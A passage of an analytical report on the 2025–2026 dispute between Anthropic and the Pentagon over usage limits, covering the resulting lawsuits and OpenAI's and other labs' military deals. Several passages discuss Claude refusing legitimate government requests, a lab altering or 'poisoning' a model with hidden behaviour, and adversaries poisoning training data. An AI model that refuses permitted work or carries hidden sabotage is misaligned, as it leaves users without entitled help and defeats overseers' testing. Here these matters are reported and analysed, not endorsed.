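The two sides are partly talking about different AI races. China could have no interest in AGI and still want AI that finds submarines or plans air strikes. Chinese military researchers had already adapted Meta's Llama. Evidence that Beijing isn't pursuing superintelligence is therefore a serious problem for Amodei's version of the argument, but much less of one for an officer who wants better software than the other side has.

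### Are the models fit for military decisions?

The critics' other main objection would apply even if the race were entirely real. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2024) complained that the debate about AI and weapons had focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected how militaries were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where a mistake can kill civilians or escalate a conflict.

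Khlaaf and Myers West identified two dangers in using commercial models for this work. Companies train the models on huge amounts of text that includes personal information, and nobody can reliably stop that information from helping an adversary find and track people. The models also give an enemy new ways to attack. An enemy who can't break into a classified network could still publish thousands of misleading web pages, and if a lab trains on them, the military's copy of the model may learn something false. Khlaaf and Myers West concluded that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data entirely separate from commercial models.

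Khlaaf also thinks the companies have oversold their products. In AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, she accuses them of winning the government's favor by promising "unsubstantiated technologies". A language model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, which makes mistakes hard to notice. Requiring a human to check the output helps less than it seems to when that person has little time and the previous answers were all fine.

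Supporters of military use can reply that reliability depends on the task. A model that is right 95% of the time is far too unreliable to choose bombing targets, but it may be excellent for choosing which of 6,000 reports to read first. It should also be compared with the tired analyst who does the job now. And models have improved a good deal since 2024, so evidence about the error rates of older ones goes out of date quickly.

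Separation has drawbacks too. The Pentagon would need its own model, trained on less data by people who had not built one before, and it might well make more mistakes than Claude or ChatGPT. Separation also wouldn't stop an adversary from using a commercial model that anyone can download.

These are sensible replies, but they rely on facts that outsiders don't have. Comparing a model with a tired analyst requires error rates for both on the same military task, ideally measured while someone is trying to deceive them. Neither the labs nor the Pentagon had published such figures for the 2025 deals. The line between safe and dangerous tasks is also unclear, since a report that a model ranks first may lead to an air strike.

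### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most on what a lab does when keeping a limit becomes expensive, and on whether it is pleased or alarmed when another American lab signs a deal.

| Main motive | Timing | Prices | Limits kept at a cost | Response to a rival's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between states | Moves follow news of foreign progress or forecasts of much more powerful AI | Low, for allied governments too | Keeps limits that don't hold the country back, and drops those that do | Welcomes another American lab's deal, but speeds up after a Chinese advance |
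| Race between labs | Moves come soon after a competitor's | Matches or undercuts the competitor | Keeps a limit only while competitors keep it | Quickly offers the same or more |
| Revenue | Moves when agencies are ready to spend | Low at first, higher once customers depend on the product | Keeps a limit if dropping it would lose more business elsewhere | Follows if the market looks worth the expense |
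| Political protection | Moves cluster around elections, new administrations and pending laws | Token prices, with public thanks to the administration | Drops a limit when powerful officials object | Seeks equal favor with officials, even if the contract is worth little |
| Influence for caution | Moves when officials are deciding how to use AI, once safeguards are ready | No clear prediction | Keeps its most important limits even if it loses the contract | Urges the rival to adopt the same limits, and doesn't copy a rival that drops them |

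## September 2025 to late 2026: Anthropic and the Pentagon break over limits on use

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use or lose its military business. Anthropic refused. The government's response led to two lawsuits, which have so far had opposite results.

### From friction to an ultimatum

Anthropic's published rules had long restricted law enforcement more than the military, and by September 2025 this was straining its relations with the Trump administration. The company's limits on domestic surveillance conflicted with work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In October David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it.

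Anthropic was meanwhile becoming more permissive with military and intelligence customers. Axios reported in October, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the company planned to let them:

- conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, as long as a person stayed in control
- get recommendations from Claude about foreign intelligence, as well as analysis
- generate military content, such as war games and training materials
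- try out possible future uses in an isolated test environment

According to the source, customers were then using Claude only for tasks like analyzing cyber threats. By January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted offensive cyber operations, so Anthropic probably carried out that part of the plan within about three months. The source said better and more reliable models had made the wider uses safe. Anthropic later gave unreliability as its reason for refusing autonomous weapons.

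That fall, the Pentagon and Anthropic also discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Starting on December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two restrictions for three months.

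On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand official policy. In his AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, Michael could hardly give Anthropic an exception without contradicting his boss.

Both sides also argued in public. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. In February, news that the military had used Claude in its Venezuela operation drew more attention to the dispute.

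Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. The Pentagon had gained this leverage by signing four labs the previous summer. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

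### What Anthropic refused and what it accepted

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He named two uses that Anthropic would not allow:

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** The contract language banned "mass surveillance of Americans".
- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Amodei defined these as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The contract language banned "lethal autonomous warfare".

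Amodei accepted many other uses. Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, and he called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". He would presumably accept a drone that finds a tank by itself only if it asks a soldier before firing. He did not permanently rule out fully autonomous weapons, which he thought might prove critical to national defense. He said Anthropic had offered to help make them reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

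In 2023 Anthropic forbade customers to develop or use weapons. By 2026 it was defending far fewer limits, and it had given up some of the others during the negotiations.

### The case for the limits

Amodei argued that current models make too many mistakes for use in weapons, where mistakes kill people. He told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. This is a reasonable position for a manufacturer to take on its own product. If a tire company says its truck tires are unsafe on aircraft, the customer should want to know why before insisting on the right to use them.

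On surveillance, Amodei argued that Congress had not updated the law for what AI can do. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. If an agency bought phone location data on 300,000 protesters, an analyst might need four hours per person to work out where they live, worship and see a doctor. Doing this for everyone would take 600 analysts a full year, so in practice no agency would try, and that protected the protesters. A model might do it in days, and the law would not replace the lost protection.

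The phrase "all lawful purposes" also restricts the Pentagon less than it seems to. The Pentagon would largely set its own limits on autonomous weapons, because its rules for them are in Directive 3000.09, which it wrote and can revise.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, since voters chose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and oversees the military, and nobody elected Amodei. In a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he said it could not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

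Even someone who shares Amodei's view of surveillance law may think Congress should fix the law. A contract binds only one supplier, and a different supplier might use the same power to impose limits that Amodei's supporters would oppose. For example, a company run by pacifists could refuse to let its software guide air defenses.

The Pentagon also worried that a limit could hamper it in the middle of a fight. For example, if 40 armed drones approached a ship at night and the crew had 90 seconds to respond, they would have about two seconds to approve each shot. A system that let a model choose the targets and fire would be a fully autonomous weapon under Amodei's definition, even though it would be destroying drones to protect sailors. The crew would not have time to ask Anthropic for an exception, but according to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon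 would have to call in real time to get one.

That is a strong objection to the exception process Michael described, but a weaker argument for using Claude, since navies have had automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades without a language model. Michael gave his account during the lawsuit, and the District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits.

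Anthropic can't reach a model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so the fear that it would switch Claude off during an operation was mostly misplaced. A contract clause doesn't stop a model from working either. Claude's training might still lead it to refuse a legitimate order that it mistook for a forbidden one, but signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not change that. The Pentagon would have to find such refusals by testing, as it would with any lab's model.

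None of these arguments shows that the Pentagon had to keep buying from Anthropic, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Both sides therefore agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic. The lawsuits were about what else the government could do to the company.

### The ban and the designation

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon hosted Claude and sold cloud services to the military, so under a literal reading it would have had to choose between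 Anthropic and the military.

The paperwork followed on March 2, when Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". He complained that the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an "approval role" in operations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. This was based on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The court records do not show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

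Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Civilian agencies had moved even faster. The Treasury, the State Department and the federal personnel office cut off Claude within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built the nuclear classifier with Anthropic, sent the company stop-work orders.

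Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had acted under two laws. Companies excluded under the 2018 supply chain law have 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On March 9, Anthropic petitioned that court and challenged everything else in a trial court in San Francisco.

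| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other actions challenged | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | None |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson |
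| Early ruling | March 26: blocked all three actions | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

### Judge Lin rules for Anthropic

In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin called the argument over Claude part of "an important public debate". She did not order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's side, and wrote that it did not have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. She objected to the penalties, reasoning that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). Breaking Defense quoted her view that the stated reasons looked "pretextual" and that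 the real motive was "unlawful retaliation".

By August Lin had seen the government's records and ruled on the merits. The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as aimed at hidden attacks. She wrote that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term, even stubbornly, is doing something quite different.

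She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps Congress requires. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but his letters only asserted that none existed. He also relied on a risk assessment by Michael, although Pentagon regulations call for one by the under secretary for intelligence.

The government's account of the risk had changed during the case. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the danger of future updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a new version before delivering it. Hidden behavior in a model is a serious concern, and testing could miss it. But every lab could plant it, and the government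 conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

The Pentagon argued that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin disagreed. In the two years that Anthropic's limits had been in force, nobody had recorded a supply chain concern, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Hegseth made his threat only after the dispute reached the press. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand.

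The government's later behavior also undercut its case for treating Anthropic as a suspected saboteur. In April, officials held talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, the company's new model with strong cybersecurity skills. News reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

Lin's reading of the motive is persuasive but not conclusive. Amodei announced his refusal and criticized the government in the same statement, so the timing of the punishment, a day later, can't show which of them provoked it. Hegseth had also threatened in private to impose the designation if Anthropic rejected the contract term. The best evidence for retaliation is Michael's memo, where he listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among his reasons.

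Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that some agencies, such as NASA and Veterans Affairs, had taken no final action that she could overturn. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

The judges in Washington were more cautious from the start about overruling the military. On April 8, with the Iran war under way, they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war.

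At the hearing in May, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both points apply equally to the models the Pentagon was buying to replace Claude. Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

The list of outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) has fifteen supporting Anthropic and one, from AFPI, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

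The court still ruled for the government. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

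The two courts drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. Lin had looked at one case of unwanted refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and saw that the agency was using the wrong version of Claude and that Anthropic helped fix the problem. The majority in Washington treated refusals as a reason to doubt the product. It has a point, since a commander cares more about whether the software works than about Anthropic's intentions. But an unreliable product hasn't necessarily been sabotaged, and the Pentagon can reject a product that fails its tests without declaring the company a security risk.

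The courts also disagreed about speech. Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that the judges had already described a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus for the designation in their April order. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

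In her dissent, Henderson read the 2018 law narrowly, much as Lin had read the older one. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes her view that the law covers suppliers who might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She thought the law's history showed a concern with hostile states, not with a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

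The majority answered that it is up to the president and the secretary to weigh the dangers of a constrained model against those of an unconstrained one. That is a good argument for letting Hegseth choose his suppliers, but it is less convincing as a reading of a law that Congress wrote to limit when he can declare a supplier a security risk.

### The Pentagon leaves and Anthropic asks for a rehearing

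The Pentagon switched to other AI models without waiting for the courts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that officials were fast-tracking the move. According to Constantin, the department's chief technology officer said that month that about 90% of its classified AI work had already moved. By early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including inside Palantir's Maven system.

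The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, roughly a month longer than Hegseth and Trump had allowed. Anthropic's technical lead therefore gave the company some temporary protection.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required. This second argument has some support in the D.C. Circuit's own decisions. Lin had cited cases in which the court required advance notice, barring real urgency, even for a Chinese company accused of military ties and for groups the government had labeled terrorist.

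A bipartisan group of former officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported in DefenseScoop on October 21. By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

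For now, both main rulings stand. Under Hegseth's post, a shipbuilder that used Claude to write code for its public website and for the Navy's sonar would have had to stop both. After Lin's ruling, it could keep using Claude for the website, but the surviving designation would still bar it from using Claude for the sonar. Many contractors may stop using Claude everywhere because that is easier than proving they have kept it out of their military work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider dropping Claude entirely.

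### What refusing cost

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. It told Lin's court that if all the penalties took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. That would be at least ten times the contract's maximum value.

Some of the damage came quickly. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration. A venture capital firm linked to Donald Trump Jr. abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

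How much Anthropic lost is less certain. Reuters reported in September that the company put its lost business in the billions, but Anthropic had an incentive to give the courts a high figure, and government lawyers noted that its valuation had risen. Lin's injunction also spared it the worst penalties from the spring onward, and in October it signed a new government-wide sales agreement with the GSA. Anthropic seems to have lost its military business and an unknown amount of private business because of the designation, while its civilian government business has largely recovered.

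Another lab deciding whether to refuse the Pentagon would have to consider the risk of a penalty as well as the loss of a contract. Even if it thought the penalty was illegal, it could expect years of litigation with an uncertain result. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

### Can a lab serve the military and keep its own limits?

For about two years, Anthropic supplied Claude to defense and intelligence agencies while keeping limits on its use. Agencies used Claude in secret work, and the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract despite the limits. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two remaining limits had never been a barrier to the military's use of its models. The arrangement failed once Hegseth decided that no AI supplier could set any limits beyond the law.

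A lab can therefore keep its limits if the customer tolerates them or if the lab is willing to lose the customer. Losing the customer also ends the lab's influence over it. Anthropic can no longer tell the Pentagon where Claude fails or ask how officers are using it. OpenAI agreed to a replacement deal within hours of the break. The limits still keep Claude out of uses that Anthropic thinks are dangerous, but they do not prevent the Pentagon from using another model for them.

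Anthropic's refusal fits a sincere wish to restrain some military uses better than it fits an attempt to keep up with other labs, gain political protection or increase revenue. Refusing left the Pentagon's business to other labs, and a company looking for political protection would have given in. Anthropic may have expected a reputation for principle to bring in more revenue than it lost, but that would have been a reckless bet after Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon.

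Anthropic's refusal is also compatible with Amodei's belief in a race between states. He opened it by stressing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and he said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The two limits he defended did not, in his view, hold America back. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of the others when the Pentagon asked, so the refusal shows only how it treated the limits it cared about most.

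The government has since made it harder for suppliers to tighten their limits after delivery. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. A lab would now need that approval even to fix a dangerous flaw in such a model.

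## 2026: the terms other labs accepted and how the models were used in war

When Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits, the Pentagon could turn to other labs. Its staff could already use Google's Gemini through a department portal, xAI had just agreed to put Grok on classified systems, and OpenAI reached a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In June, a Pentagon official said in a sworn statement that Grok had helped American forces strike Iran.

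### GenAI.mil

The staff portal, GenAI.mil, gives the Pentagon's 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors one place to use commercial AI. The Pentagon opened it on December 9, 2025, with Gemini as "the first of several frontier AI capabilities", according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Google Cloud (2025) described it as a tool for unclassified work. It is approved at Impact Level 5, the level just below the one for Secret information.

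Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff waited much longer than the announcements suggested.

| Model | Announced for the portal | Available to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | December 9, 2025 | December 9, 2025 |
| Grok | December 22, 2025 | August 31, 2026 |
| ChatGPT | February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 |
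| Claude | December 2025, as one of the models to come | Not added, because of the dispute |

Google was the only lab on GenAI.mil for more than eight months, though press releases implied that staff could choose among three labs by the spring. The Pentagon had aimed to add Grok in "early 2026", according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February, and an OpenAI official expected to see it on the portal in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

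Most of the work is routine. The Department of War lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT. One official told Nextgov that Gemini was good for searching and ChatGPT for text. The Pentagon also wanted Grok to provide live information from X, Musk's social network.

James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI when Trump returned to office, and that 1.7 million had now used GenAI.mil. He counted about half a million of them as "power users" who seem to use it almost daily, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly count higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal. Mazol's total was probably out of date,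 since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same one in early July, before ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

Many of these people seem to have used it lightly, at least at first. By May 1 the Pentagon counted 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" over five months. Even 99 million prompts would average about 76 per person, or fewer than four a week.

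### OpenAI's agreement

GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work. The fight with Anthropic was mostly about classified networks, and OpenAI agreed to put its models there on February 27, the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, the company named three things it would not let the Pentagon do with its technology:

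- conduct mass surveillance inside the United States
- direct autonomous weapons
- automate high-stakes decisions, as in "social credit" systems that score citizens' behavior

The first two are close to Anthropic's limits, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* described OpenAI's conditions as "functionally identical". The Intercept concluded nearly the opposite, that the deal allows any use the government considers legal.

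OpenAI published only part of the contract, but that part supports The Intercept's reading on weapons. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had rejected. It may not use them to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets. If they approved one, this clause probably would not keep an OpenAI model out of it, whereas Anthropic's flat ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have prevented such a use.

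The surveillance clause initially had the same weakness. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. Amodei complained that existing law lets agencies buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant.

On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon addressed much of this complaint by adding language that rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

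The added clause seems to restrict the Pentagon more than the law does, but it covers only intentional surveillance. If an analyst uses a model to map the phone contacts of a foreign arms smuggler, and the map includes 4,000 Americans who once called the same shipping office, the Pentagon could say that it never set out to watch them.

OpenAI also said its limits would still apply if the rules changed, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for just one document, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which it cites for testing requirements. The clause about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

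### How OpenAI planned to enforce its limits

OpenAI had a stronger case on enforcement. It claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It also criticized other labs for weakening their safeguards and relying on usage policies, which fairly described Claude Gov.

| | OpenAI, from March 2026 | Anthropic, before the break |
|---|---|---|
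| Surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | No mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control by the model where law or policy requires human control | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| Where the model runs | Only in the cloud | Partners' classified cloud systems |
| Safety software | OpenAI runs and updates it | It scores prompts but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
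| The lab's staff | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part | Anthropic can't see prompts and depends on what customers tell it |

If this works as described, OpenAI would be much more likely than Anthropic to notice if the Pentagon broke the terms, and could then end the contract. Such checks may make a weaker rule protect people better than a strict one that nobody can check.

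OpenAI's cloud-only contract, however, is a weaker safeguard against fully autonomous weapons than the company suggested. OpenAI said the contract rules them out because they would need a model running on the device itself. That is a good argument about a small drone whose radio link an enemy can jam. But an air-defense battery on a base could be connected by cable to a data center, where a model could pick targets and send back firing orders without human approval. OpenAI would then have to rely on its software and staff to catch this.

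OpenAI's staff may also have trouble reporting misuse. An engineer with a clearance might see a misuse that is itself classified and be unable to describe it to an executive without one. In March, six Democratic senators asked OpenAI what procedure it had for such cases.

OpenAI's control over its safety software may also have shrunk since it signed. Under the presidential memorandum of June 2026, suppliers need the government's approval before they degrade or modify a model that troops depend on. Officials could say that a stricter filter degrades the model.

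Demonstrators protested the agreement on March 6 by setting up mock killer robots in front of the Capitol, and some OpenAI employees backed Anthropic in court.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The released contract papers also raise doubt about what OpenAI had been asked to supply. The Intercept obtained a document labeled P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, indicates that the company agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

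OpenAI says that it never agreed to this wording, which it calls part of an early Pentagon draft.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days after the first confirmation, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the right one would follow, but gave no date.

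A Pentagon spokesman later said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This would be true even if OpenAI had accepted the phrase on February 6 and the two sides had dropped it from the newer version they signed on February 27. OpenAI's denial is broader and would be false if that had happened. The February 27 version has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text below it.

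Somebody most likely released a draft by mistake, since OpenAI and the Pentagon both now say so and the real contract could expose a lie. But they could settle the matter by publishing one paragraph.

Anthropic had openly trained Claude Gov to refuse less, which also makes the wording less significant than it first appears. But "minimal" is stronger than "less", and OpenAI told the public on February 28 that it was not supplying models with their "guardrails off". A model could refuse very little while separate software checked for forbidden uses, but OpenAI's promise would then depend almost entirely on that software.

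### Eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks, from Secret to its most highly classified systems. The number of companies varies across news reports and later documents. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. Senator Warren counted eight in July.

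The counts of seven and eight companies were both correct when published. The morning's press release named seven, and the Pentagon added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Oracle (2026) published its own notice the same day. The current version of the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight.

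Only some of the eight are frontier labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supply the cloud systems that models run on, and Nvidia makes the chips. Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, was building open models but had not yet released one publicly.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies in the announcement were still working out the details of their contracts. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay.

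All eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use". The public can't tell whether Google or SpaceX obtained anything like OpenAI's extra clauses. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, said on CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that the one partner had not wanted to work in the way the Pentagon wanted.

Google and xAI have presented their Pentagon work as an achievement. Google advertised its security approvals when GenAI.mil opened, and xAI said in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) that it was "proud" the Pentagon had chosen it. More than 600 Google employees demanded that the company not supply AI for classified military work, according to L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran*. Google signed an agreement for such work, although it had given up Project Maven after a larger staff protest in 2018.

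### What senators asked

Members of Congress tried to find out what the companies had agreed to. On March 25 Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators sent nine questions each to OpenAI, Amazon and xAI, with answers due on April 3. The letters, published by Senator Warner's office (2026), asked among other things:

- whether the companies had trained or tested the models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight
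- whether their contracts required a human to supervise autonomous attacks
- which legally enforceable terms prevented bulk surveillance of Americans
- when a company would go along with an unlawful use
- whether a contract stopped the company from telling Congress about misuse

The senators also asked whether the companies could "second-guess" or impede military decisions, which was the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic. They called Anthropic's two limits reasonable. They held that Congress is ultimately responsible for setting binding rules, but that suppliers may fairly insist on their own safeguards until it does.

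In July Warren (2026) put ten questions to Hegseth. She asked for the full contracts with all eight companies, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them terms that it had refused Anthropic. She also asked whether the military uses AI to select targets, how it checks the results, and whether the contracts allow "incidental" surveillance of Americans. She objected that the Pentagon had cited only the amount of use as evidence that its adoption of AI was succeeding. The number of prompts does not measure how many of the answers were wrong.

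### Venezuela and the Iran war

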